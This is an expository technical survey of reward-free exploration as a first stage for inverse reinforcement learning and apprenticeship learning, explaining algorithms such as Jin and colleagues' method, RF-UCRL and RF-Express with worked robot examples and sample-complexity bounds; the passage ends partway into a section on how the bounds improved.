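# Reward-free exploration as a first stage for inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

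## What must a learner find out when it has demonstrations but no reward and no model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Someone has to specify that reward, which is hard for many tasks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, which involves trading off speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and many other things. Although they were competent drivers, they did not believe they could specify how much weight to give each. Demonstrating the task is easier. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from an expert's demonstrations which rewards would explain the behaviour. Apprenticeship learning, or imitation learning, uses the demonstrations to find a way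 of acting that does about as well as the expert.

Most methods for inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning try out many candidate rewards, and evaluating each one requires knowing what would happen if the learner acted on it. A learner without a model of its environment has to explore to find out. Reward-free exploration, which Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues introduced in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gathers data once, without a reward, so that the learner can afterwards plan for any reward it is given. This makes it a natural first stage for both tasks, and since 2023 several groups have worked out what the combination guarantees and how much data it needs.

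### The environment and the value of a policy

The standard description of such an environment is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). The learner acts in episodes of H steps. At each step it sees which of S states it is in and picks one of A actions. The environment then moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the state and the action. These transition probabilities are called the model, or the dynamics. A reward function assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$ to taking action a in state s at step h. An MDP with no reward function specified is called an MDP without reward.

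The running example is a robot on a floor of S = 20 cells, with A = 4 moves and H = 10 steps per episode. Its wheels sometimes slip, so a move can end in the wrong cell. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's total is at most 10. The learner should come within ε = 0.5 of its target, a twentieth of that maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Even in this small world, the model has 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 combinations of step, cell and move, each with its own distribution over 20 next cells.

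A policy π fixes, for every step and state, how likely the learner is to take each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode on average. Its occupancy measure, $d_h^\pi(s,a)$, is the probability that a learner following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, one can compute the value step by step, and at each step the average reward is each possible reward times the probability of collecting it:

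$$V^\pi(r) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big] \;=\; \sum_{h,s,a} r_h(s,a)\; d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

If the robot earns 1 for standing in cell 7 at the last step and nothing otherwise, the value of a policy is the probability that the robot is in cell 7 at that step. Trial and error usually mixes the occupancy measure with the reward, but the formula separates them. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the dynamics, not on the reward, which enters only as a list of 800 weights. A learner that can predict the occupancy measure of every policy can therefore calculate the value of every policy under any reward.

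### Two tasks with the same input

IRL and apprenticeship learning both start from demonstrations, i.e. episodes in which an expert followed its policy $\pi^E$, but they return different outputs.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an IRL problem as an MDP without a reward, paired with an expert's policy. A solution is a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. Every problem has many solutions. Zhao, Wang and Bai point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because all policies then have the same value and so all are optimal. Theorists therefore often try to find the feasible reward set, which contains every solution. People want the reward itself because they can inspect it to understand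 the expert's motives, or use it to train another agent after the environment has changed.

Apprenticeship learning returns a policy. The usual measure of success is the imitation gap, $V^{\pi^E} - V^{\pi}$, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the expert's true reward. The learner never sees that reward, but the gap is zero if its occupancy measure equals the expert's, because the formula above then gives the two policies the same value under every reward. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their policy comes close to the expert's performance even where the algorithm fails to recover the expert's reward.

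In either task, the learner must find out what the expert does and how the environment responds to actions, including those the expert never takes. It can estimate the expert's occupancy measure by counting how often the expert visits each cell in the demonstrations, but they don't show what happens in cells the expert avoids. Suppose the expert robot never turns into the left-hand corridor. Perhaps the corridor is unpleasant, or perhaps it leads away from somewhere good. A learner that does not know where the corridor goes cannot tell whether a candidate reward makes the expert's route the best one.

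### Guess, solve, compare, repeat

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows how the classical methods proceed. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features (whether the car has just hit something, whether it is in the middle lane) with unknown weights. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, the average amount of each feature that it accumulates, with later steps discounted. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

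1. Find the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin.
2. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise solve a reinforcement learning problem with those weights as the reward, and add the resulting policy to the collection.
4. Compute or estimate the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 1.

When the loop stops, no choice of weights puts the expert more than ε above every policy in the collection. This holds for the true weights, so at least one policy in the collection is within ε of the expert under the true reward. The number of rounds grows roughly as k/ε², ignoring a logarithmic factor and the effect of discounting.

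The same pattern appeared earlier in economics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to an algorithm that John Rust proposed in 1987, in which an outer loop adjusts the reward parameters and an inner loop solves the whole decision problem again for each setting. Adversarial imitation learning also follows this pattern. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a game in which one player picks the reward that best distinguishes the learner from the expert, and the other improves the policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents IRL in general as two coupled steps that repeat.

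The computation needed for each pass through the loop depends almost entirely on whether the learner has a model. With a model, the learner can plan backwards from the last step. For every state and action, it averages the value of the possible next states, keeps the result, and moves one step earlier. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a closely related planner takes on the order of H·S²·A operations. For the robot, that is 10 × 400 × 4 = 16,000 operations, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. Abbeel and Ng's grid-world experiments also had a model and used an exact solver as the subroutine.

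Without a model, the learner has to act in the environment to learn about it. Rust's inner loop needs either a formula for the transition probabilities, which the *Lecture Note* calls "rare outside textbook problems", or a separate estimate of them. If the learner has neither and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in each pass, it has to search the environment afresh for each guessed reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case such a method needs on the order of $A^H$ interactions to bring the gap between its return and the expert's down to half the best possible return. For the robot, with A = 4 and H = 10, that would be 4¹⁰, about a million. But the worst case requires an environment with very many states. Where the states are few enough to list, careful exploration keeps the number of interactions in one pass polynomial in S, A and H.

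Even then, a reward-driven algorithm has to collect additional episodes for each reward function, as Jin and colleagues observe. The learner can reuse its old episodes, but nothing guarantees that they will help. An algorithm seeking a reward in cell 7 collects its episodes on the way to cell 7, and the next guess may place the reward in cell 15. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the amount of data a learner needs depends on how well the data match the policy it wants to find.

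In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the loop entirely, calling it a major bottleneck. Their method trains a generative model on the expert's actions, infers from it how the expert ranks nearby actions, and uses that ranking to recover first the values and then the reward, each in a single stage. On four simulated control benchmarks, it trained two to three times faster than the fastest competing methods. The method saves computing time, but it works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so it does not show how a learner should collect data about an unfamiliar environment.

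### Two budgets

Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, measure the two kinds of data separately. Expert sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a method needs to reach a given accuracy, and interaction complexity is the number of episodes the learner must run itself. The two are not interchangeable, because a demonstration takes a skilled person's time, while an episode puts wear on a robot or only takes simulator time. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a separate lower bound for each.

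Theorists state both budgets in big-O notation. O(f) means at most a constant times f, and Ω(f) means at least a constant times f. A tilde, as in Õ(f), signals that the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors. It matters how much this can hide. Jin and colleagues summarise the cost of their exploration method as Õ(H⁵S²A/ε²) episodes, and their theorem in full reads

$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right],\qquad \iota=\log\frac{SAH}{\delta\epsilon},$$

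with an unspecified constant c. For the robot, the short formula gives 640 million. Setting δ = 0.05 makes the logarithm ι about 10, which raises the first term to some 6.6 billion. The second term, which the summary drops because it matters less as ε shrinks, is about two million times larger still at ε = 0.5. Later methods do much better, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives the current rate as Õ(H³S²A/ε²). Still, nobody should plan an experiment around such numbers. They serve to compare methods, and for that purpose the sensible course is to drop constants and logarithms throughout and look at the ratios.

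Read this way, the bounds show how many fewer demonstrations a learner needs when it has a model. The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action wherever the data contain one and never interacts with the environment. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that with N demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the expected imitation gap of behavioural cloning is of the order of SH²/N. One factor of H arises because the learner has H chances to make a mistake, and the other because an early mistake can spoil the rest of the episode. The robot then needs 4,000 demonstrations to reach a gap of 0.5. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the gap falls to the order of SH^{3/2}/N at this accuracy, and about 1,265 demonstrations are enough.

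Learning the model from the demonstrations as well is inefficient. Xu and colleagues list the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's method when it learns the dynamics only from demonstrations, and the larger term is H⁸S³A/ε⁵, or about 10¹⁴ demonstrations for the robot. The bound may well be loose, but it shows why one would want to collect separate data by exploring.

### What the learner may ask for

Papers in this field assume quite different kinds of access, and their bounds are comparable only where the access is the same.

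The most favorable assumption about the environment is a generative model, which lets the learner choose any state, action and step and receive a sampled next state. In the robot example, the learner could place the robot in any cell. Metelli and colleagues assume such access to both the environment and the expert, so their learner can also query the expert's action in any state. This removes the exploration problem, because the learner can request samples for all 800 combinations. With ordinary episodes, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli call a forward model in *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the learner starts where the environment puts it and must reach a cell to learn anything about it. If even the best policy reaches some cell only once in a thousand episodes, each sample from that cell takes about a thousand episodes.

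Access to the expert also varies. Often the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot ask for more. In other work the learner can consult the expert in whatever state it has reached. Zhao and colleagues let the expert answer with either an action drawn from its policy or a yes or no on whether it might take the learner's last action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the expert produce the trajectory, and contrasts this with earlier work in which the expert annotates the learner's trajectory. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even a learner free to query the expert during N episodes can do no better in the worst case, up to a constant, than one that clones N recorded demonstrations.

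Papers differ in what they mean by "online". Zhao and colleagues use it for both running episodes and querying the expert along the way. In *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli use it only for the dynamics. Their demonstrations are a fixed set and the learner explores the environment by itself, which they consider the usual situation in practice. This setting also suits the two budgets best, since each kind of data has its own source.

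### Reducing one problem to another

In *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015), Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues define a reduction as a way of breaking a complex problem into simpler ones whose solutions together solve the original. Their standard example is sorting items into k classes with k yes-or-no predictors, one per class. If the predictors err at an average rate of e, the combined classifier errs at a rate of at most (k − 1)e, so ten predictors with an average error rate of 1% give a combined rate of at most 9%. Knowing how errors carry over in this way makes a reduction useful.

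Swamy and colleagues object that the classical loop turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into the hard problem of reinforcement learning, which it then solves repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues, and independently Xu and colleagues, instead reduce imitation to reward-free exploration, so that the learner has to do the hard part only once.

The learner first explores the environment without any reward, until the value its estimated model assigns to each policy is close to the true value under every reward. It then runs an IRL or apprenticeship method designed for known dynamics on this model and the demonstrations, without returning to the environment. The final error is at most a small multiple of the model's error, plus the error that the demonstrations and the method would leave with an exact model.

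## How can an agent explore so that it can plan for any reward chosen later?

A learner that has no reward and simply moves at random fails to explore even simple environments. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on a chain of 31 states, where the learner starts in the middle, an episode lasts 20 steps, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The random learner did not reach either end, because random steps tend to cancel out. Jin and colleagues note that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach the far corner of an environment. If the reward turns out to lie in a place the walk has not reached, the data contain nothing to plan with. The learner therefore needs something other than a reward to guide its exploration.

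### Two phases and one promise

Jin and colleagues split the task into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner runs K episodes without rewards and chooses the policy for each one in the light of the earlier ones. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function r and has to compute a good policy $\hat\pi_r$ from the recorded data alone. The cost of a method is the number of episodes K that it needs for the following guarantee, where $V^*(r)$ is the value of the best policy under r:

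$$\Pr\Big(\text{for every reward } r:\;\; V^*(r)-V^{\hat\pi_r}(r)\le \epsilon\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Because "for every reward" stands inside the probability in the guarantee above, the data are good for all rewards at once, except in a fraction δ of cases. Jin and colleagues even let an adversary design the reward after exploration ends. A weaker guarantee would let the method fail with probability δ on each reward separately. With δ = 0.05, an IRL method that tried 100 candidate rewards could expect about five failures, without knowing which ones they were. It might do even worse, because it chooses each candidate after seeing the results for the last one, which could lead it towards the rewards for which the data are misleading.

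They assume that the learner is given the full reward function. If it could only observe rewards as it collected them, little would change, because data that cover the environment well enough to learn the transitions are also enough to learn the reward.

### States that no policy reaches often

A learner cannot estimate every transition probability accurately if it cannot reach some of the states. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state example. The learner starts in $s_0$ and picks one of two actions, which takes it to another state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. It can reach $s_1$ and $s_3$ easily, but no action leads to $s_4$. The second action gives it the best chance of reaching $s_2$, but this works only once in a million episodes.

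A learner would need millions of episodes to find out anything about $s_2$, but it would gain almost nothing from them. Suppose that $s_2$ gives the maximum reward at every step. A policy that aims for $s_2$ reaches it with a probability of one in a million and then collects at most H, so ignoring $s_2$ reduces the expected reward by at most H/1,000,000 per episode.

Jin and colleagues turn this into a definition. A state s at step h is significant, for a threshold θ, if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least θ:

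$$\max_\pi \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_h = s)\;\ge\;\theta .$$

With θ = 1/100,000, the states $s_2$ and $s_4$ are insignificant. A small enough θ limits the total error from all insignificant states. At each step there are at most S of them, any policy is in each with probability below θ, and a wrong prediction there changes the value by at most H. Over H steps, the total error is at most H²Sθ, so setting θ = ε/(2SH²) keeps it below ε/2. For the robot on its 20 cells, θ is 0.5/4,000 = 1/8,000, so at each step the learner may ignore any cell that every policy reaches at that step in fewer than one in 8,000 episodes.

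### One search for every state and step

To cover the significant states, Jin and colleagues turn the missing reward into many artificial ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state s and a step h. Define a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. As with the reward for cell 7, the best policy is the one most likely to get there.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for $N_0$ episodes, and keep all the $N_0$ policies it used. Change each of them so that it picks its action uniformly at random once it is in s at step h.
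3. Do the same for every other state and step, and put all the policies into one pool.
4. Run N further episodes. For each one, draw a policy at random from the pool and record the trajectory.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If action a in state s at step h led to s′ in 30 of 40 cases, the estimate is 0.75.
6. When a reward arrives, plan for it in the estimated model.

For the robot, steps 1 to 3 require 200 searches, one for each of the 20 cells at each of the 10 time steps. The procedure's last step can use any planner, exact or approximate, as long as its error is small.

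The choice of algorithm in step 2 matters because many reinforcement learning algorithms guarantee only that their policies fall short of the best one by at most a fixed amount, say 0.01. This guarantee is useless for a cell that the best policy reaches once in a thousand episodes, because a policy that never reaches it also meets the guarantee. Jin and colleagues use EULER, an algorithm by Zanette and Brunskill, whose guarantee tightens when the best achievable value is small. If $N_0$ is large enough, the policies that EULER tries for a significant state reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best policy does.

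The guarantee for the whole pool follows by multiplying. Write $\mu_h(s,a)$ for the probability that an episode from step 4 takes action a in state s at step h. Compared with the policy that does this most often, the data lose a factor of 2 because EULER is imperfect, a factor of A because the action is random, and a factor of SH because only one policy in SH belongs to the search for this state and step. So, for every significant state,

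$$\max_{\pi,a}\;\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\;\le\;2SAH .$$

For the robot, the ratio is 1,600. If some policy gets the robot into cell 15 at step 6 in half of its episodes, each of the four moves from there appears in the recorded data at least once in about every 3,200 episodes. In practice the moves should appear more often, because the robot also passes through cell 15 when searching for other cells.

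Two older approaches can also provide coverage. One rewards the learner for entering any state it has not yet visited often enough, as in the classic R-MAX algorithm. The other searches for a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues calculate that both would need far more samples than their own method, although they add that a sharper analysis might lower the figure for the second.

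The theory behind their own method gives $N_0$ and N only up to unspecified constants, so nobody can tell when to stop. Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out this problem and left the method out of their experiments as "mostly theoretical". The method also throws away most of the data from its searches, since only the episodes of step 4 enter the model. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* avoids much of this waste by replacing the separate searches with one run of an online algorithm, which reuses samples as it works through a sequence of constructed rewards.

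### One model, two opposite rewards

A small example shows what the planning phase does with such data. A robot starts in a hall and has three steps. At step 1 it takes the left or the right door, which usually lead to the kitchen and the workshop respectively. At step 2 it tries either to stay where it is or to leave for the other room. At step 3 the episode ends. After 200 episodes of exploration, the counts are as follows:

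| Step | Room | Move | Times tried | Then in kitchen | Then in workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Left door | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | Hall | Right door | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | Kitchen | Stay | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 2 | Kitchen | Leave | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | Workshop | Stay | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | Workshop | Leave | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Now someone sets a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen at step 3. Planning works backward from the end. From the kitchen, staying succeeds with an estimated probability of 54/60 = 0.9 and leaving with 0.2, so the robot should stay. From the workshop, leaving (0.75) is better than staying (0.4). At step 1, the left door is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87 and the right door 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.795, so the robot should take the left door.

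The person then changes the reward to 1 for being in the workshop at step 3. The counts stay the same, but only the last column now earns the reward. The best choice at step 2 is to leave if the robot is in the kitchen (0.8) and to stay if it is in the workshop (0.6). The left door is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the right door 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. Both decisions at step 2 have reversed, but the robot should still take the left door towards the kitchen, because getting from there to the workshop is more reliable than staying in the workshop. A learner that had explored only to maximize the first reward might have had no reason to try leaving the kitchen, and then it could not have found this plan.

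### How errors in the model become errors in value

The estimates in the table are not exact. Suppose the left door really leads to the kitchen with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8, staying in the kitchen works with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, and the other estimates are correct. How wrong are the calculated values?

Write $p_h(s'|s,a)$ for the true transition probabilities and $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$ for the estimated ones. Let $V_h(s)$ be the reward that a fixed policy still expects to collect from state s at step h onwards, and $\hat V_h(s)$ the same quantity calculated in the model. If the policy takes action a in s, both equal the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state:

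$$V_h(s)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s').$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the immediate reward. Adding and subtracting $\sum p_h \hat V_{h+1}$ then splits what remains into two parts:

$$\hat V_h(s)-V_h(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p_h-p_h\big)(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')\;+\;\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,\big(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}\big)(s').$$

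The first sum is the damage done by the wrong probabilities at this step. The other is the error at the next step, averaged over where the policy really goes. One can split that error in the same way, and so on until the episode ends. This leaves only the one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy makes the move concerned, which is its occupancy measure:

$$\hat V^\pi-V^\pi=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p_h-p_h\big)(s'|s,a)\,\hat V^\pi_{h+1}(s').$$

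In the example, the plan for the kitchen reward has an estimated value of 0.87 and a true value of 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.825, a difference of 0.045. By the formula, this difference is the sum of the contributions from two mistakes. The mistake about the left door shifts a probability of 0.05 from the workshop, worth 0.75, to the kitchen, worth 0.9, and contributes 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The mistake about staying in the kitchen affects only the 75% of episodes in which the robot is there, and contributes 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. The plan for the workshop reward never stays in the kitchen, so the second mistake does not affect it, and its estimated value is wrong by only 0.01.

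The formula also shows why the coverage guarantee is enough. Jin and colleagues prove that after N recorded episodes the mean squared one-step error, taken over the states in the data with one action per state, is of the order of H²S/N. Another policy may visit the badly estimated places more often than the data did, but at a significant state never more than 2SAH times as often. Its mean squared error at one step is then at most of the order of 2SAH × H²S/N, and taking the square root and adding up H steps gives

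$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{N}}\;+\;H^2S\theta .$$

The second term accounts for the error from ignoring the insignificant states. Setting the first term equal to ε gives the paper's figure of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. The argument holds for any policy and any rewards between 0 and 1.

### Exploring where the predictions could be most wrong

Searching for single states is an indirect way to make the value error small. Kaufmann and colleagues reduce the error directly with an algorithm called RF-UCRL (reward-free upper-confidence reinforcement learning). Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proposed almost the same algorithm in 1994 for the easier task of finding a good policy for one reward.

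The learner cannot calculate its own error, since it does not know the true probabilities, but it can calculate an upper bound. For this it needs the mirror image of the derivation above. Splitting the difference the other way round weights the one-step errors by the estimated probabilities, which the learner knows, and multiplies them by the true values, which it does not know but which are at most H − h after step h. Let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of times it has tried action a in state s at step h. With high probability, the total difference between the estimated and the true distribution over next states is at most $\sqrt{2\beta/n_h(s,a)}$, where β grows roughly like S plus log(1/δ), up to logarithms. This gives a bound that the learner can work out backwards from the last step, starting from $U_{H+1}=0$:

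$$U_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h,\;\;(H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}}+\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\max_b U_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}.$$

The square-root term, called a bonus, is large for moves that the learner has rarely tried. For a move it has never tried, the bound takes its maximum, H − h. The bound holds for every reward because the immediate reward cancelled out, and for every policy because the maximum over b covers the worst case, in which the policy next makes the move whose consequences are least certain.

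In each episode, RF-UCRL takes the action with the largest U at every step, then records what happened and updates the bound. It stops once $U_1$ at the starting state is at most ε/2 for every action.

In the three-room example, if β is constant, the bonuses at step 2 are proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Leaving is the less-tried move in each room, so it has the larger bonus, with $1/\sqrt n$ equal to 1/√50 = 0.141 in the kitchen and 1/√40 = 0.158 in the workshop. The robot has used both doors equally often, so its choice at step 1 depends on the expected bonus at step 2. The expected value of $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.8 × 0.141 + 0.2 × 0.158 = 0.145 for the left door and 0.3 × 0.141 + 0.7 × 0.158 = 0.153 for the right door. In the next episode, the robot therefore takes the right door and tries to leave whichever room it ends up in.

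This rule doesn't need a list of significant states. A cell that the robot almost never reaches may have the largest possible bound, but the sum weights that bound by a tiny estimated probability, so the cell has little effect on where the learner explores. Exploration also has to end. As long as the bound at the start exceeds ε/2, the next episode has to pass through moves with sizeable bonuses, and each visit shrinks them. Over T episodes without stopping, the starting bounds add up to more than Tε/2, but Kaufmann and colleagues show that the total of the bonuses grows only like √T, up to logarithms, so the learner must eventually stop. Their bound on the number of episodes is lower than that of Jin and colleagues by a factor of H, and much lower when δ is very small.

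On the chain of 31 states, RF-UCRL explored to both ends. Kaufmann and colleagues then put a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and measured how well each learner estimated the best achievable value. RF-UCRL did nearly as well as a learner that used a generative model to sample every state and action equally often. A version that was given the reward from the start did better than both, because it spent its episodes on the right half of the chain. Kaufmann and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small grid world. RF-UCRL worked better in these environments when they dropped the cap of H − h from the bound, which remains valid without it. Although the environments are toy ones, the results suggest that the bound is a sensible guide even with far fewer episodes than the theory requires.

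*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out a drawback of RF-UCRL's greedy rule, which is that the policy must be updated after every episode. If the learner has to use one policy for a whole batch of episodes, it keeps making the same uncertain moves even after the first few episodes have resolved the uncertainty. The paper's algorithm therefore chooses the policy that it expects to leave the least uncertainty at the end of the batch. In a similar double chain, it did significantly better than RF-UCRL when the batches were large.

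### A bonus that shrinks faster

Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the greedy rule but change the bonus. Their algorithm, RF-Express, calculates

$$W_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\;\;15H^2\,\frac{\beta}{n_h(s,a)}+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\max_{b}W_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\},$$

and takes the action with the largest W. The bonus now shrinks like 1/n instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The factor 1 + 1/H makes the bound slightly larger at each step, but over H steps this amounts to less than a factor of e. W itself does not bound the error. Writing $W_1$ for its largest value at the starting state, Ménard and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every reward,

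$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\;\le\;3e\sqrt{W_1}+W_1 ,$$

and the learner stops when the right-hand side is at most ε/2.

The error of an average of $n$ samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is why earlier algorithms used bonuses with that rate. The square of the error shrinks like $1/n$. RF-Express can use a $1/n$ bonus because it adds up squared errors along the episode and takes the square root only once, at the end, whereas RF-UCRL takes it at every step.

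This saves episodes because the worst case cannot happen at every step. Wrong probabilities do harm only if the possible next states differ in value. If the robot will collect the same reward wherever it lands, it makes no difference that the learner has misjudged where it will land. What counts is thus the variance of the next state's value. RF-UCRL allows for a range of up to H − h at each step, i.e. a variance of the order of H², which over H steps comes to H³. But the variances of the separate steps add up, on average, to the variance of the whole episode's reward, and since that reward lies between 0 and H, its variance is at most H². Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

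$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h \text{variance at step } h}\;\times\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h \text{average of }\beta/n_h}\;\le\;H\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h \text{average of }\beta/n_h}\,,$$

where the averages run over the moves that the policy makes in the model. The error bound is smaller by a factor of √H, and because the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the error, RF-Express needs fewer of them by a factor of H. For the robot, that is a factor of ten.

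Earlier algorithms with access to the reward used the same trick by estimating the variances from data. A reward-free learner cannot do this, because the variances depend on a reward it does not have. Ménard and colleagues instead replace the sum of the variances with H², which is valid for any reward. This leaves only the sum of the terms β/n to control, and these terms depend only on the counts.

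The new bonus also changes where the learner goes. If it has tried one move 100 times and another 25 times, the less familiar move scores twice as high as the other with the old bonus, but scores four times as high with the new one. After trying a move, RF-Express is therefore quicker to turn to others, which Ménard and colleagues describe as being more exploratory. They also interpret W as a bound, up to a factor of H², on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between whole episodes in the model and whole episodes in the real environment, for the policy where that divergence is greatest. RF-Express in effect looks for and runs the policy whose episodes the model might predict worst.

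### Good plans and accurate values

The promise that Jin and colleagues set out to keep concerns only planning. All three algorithms deliver something stronger, which Xu and colleagues call uniform policy evaluation. A learned model has this property if, with high probability, it gives every policy nearly its true value under every reward:

$$\Pr\Big(\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every policy } \pi:\;\;|\hat V^\pi(r)-V^\pi(r)|\le\epsilon\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

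Good plans follow from this at once. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the real environment for some reward, and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the model. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The other two brackets are evaluation errors. If neither exceeds ε/2, the plan is within ε of the best possible, which is why RF-UCRL and RF-Express stop exploring at ε/2. An approximate planner adds its own error to the middle bracket.

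The converse is false, because a model can support perfect planning for every reward and still misestimate the value of policies. If the robot's moves have no effect, and it always ends up in the kitchen or the workshop with equal probability, then a model that wrongly puts the probability of the kitchen at 90% for every move still leads to perfect plans. Only the immediate rewards distinguish one move from another, and the model has those right. But under the kitchen reward it values any policy at 0.9, when the true value is 0.5. An imitation method would compare the expert's demonstrations, which end in the kitchen half the time, with the learner's predicted 90%, and would find a large difference between two policies that behave identically.

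Algorithms built for planning also provide accurate values because the learner explores without a reward and so cannot tell which policies will matter later. Any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others, so the learner cannot safely leave out any policy. The proofs therefore bound the value error for all policies at once, and good plans follow from that bound. Xu and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues prove uniform policy evaluation as a lemma for their main theorem, and that in RF-UCRL and RF-Express it follows from the error bound together with the stopping rule. Uniform evaluation is a by-product of these methods, so an algorithm that guaranteed only good plans would need a separate check before anyone used it for imitation.

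*Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) studies a learner that explores only to evaluate a fixed set of policies it is given, including under every possible reward. This suits someone who already has a few candidate policies to compare. An apprenticeship method produces its policies as it runs and cannot list them before exploring, so it needs a model that is accurate for any policy it might produce.

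## Why does exploring for every reward cost more than exploring for one?

A learner that knows its reward can skip much of what a reward-free learner has to find out. In single-reward exploration, which Kaufmann and colleagues call best-policy identification, the learner stops once it can identify a policy within ε of the best for that reward. For the robot on its 20 cells, the best bounds are about 320,000 episodes for one reward and 6.4 million for all rewards, a ratio equal to the number of cells.

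### How the bounds came down

Two bounds are comparable only if they make the same assumption about whether the transition probabilities may change from step to step. If the robot's wheels slip in the same way throughout the episode, it has 20 × 4 = 80 distributions to learn, and all ten steps provide data on each of them. If the wheels may slip differently at each step, perhaps because they heat up, it has 800 distributions to learn, and data from step 3 can't be used to estimate those at step 4. This typically multiplies the amount of data needed by H.

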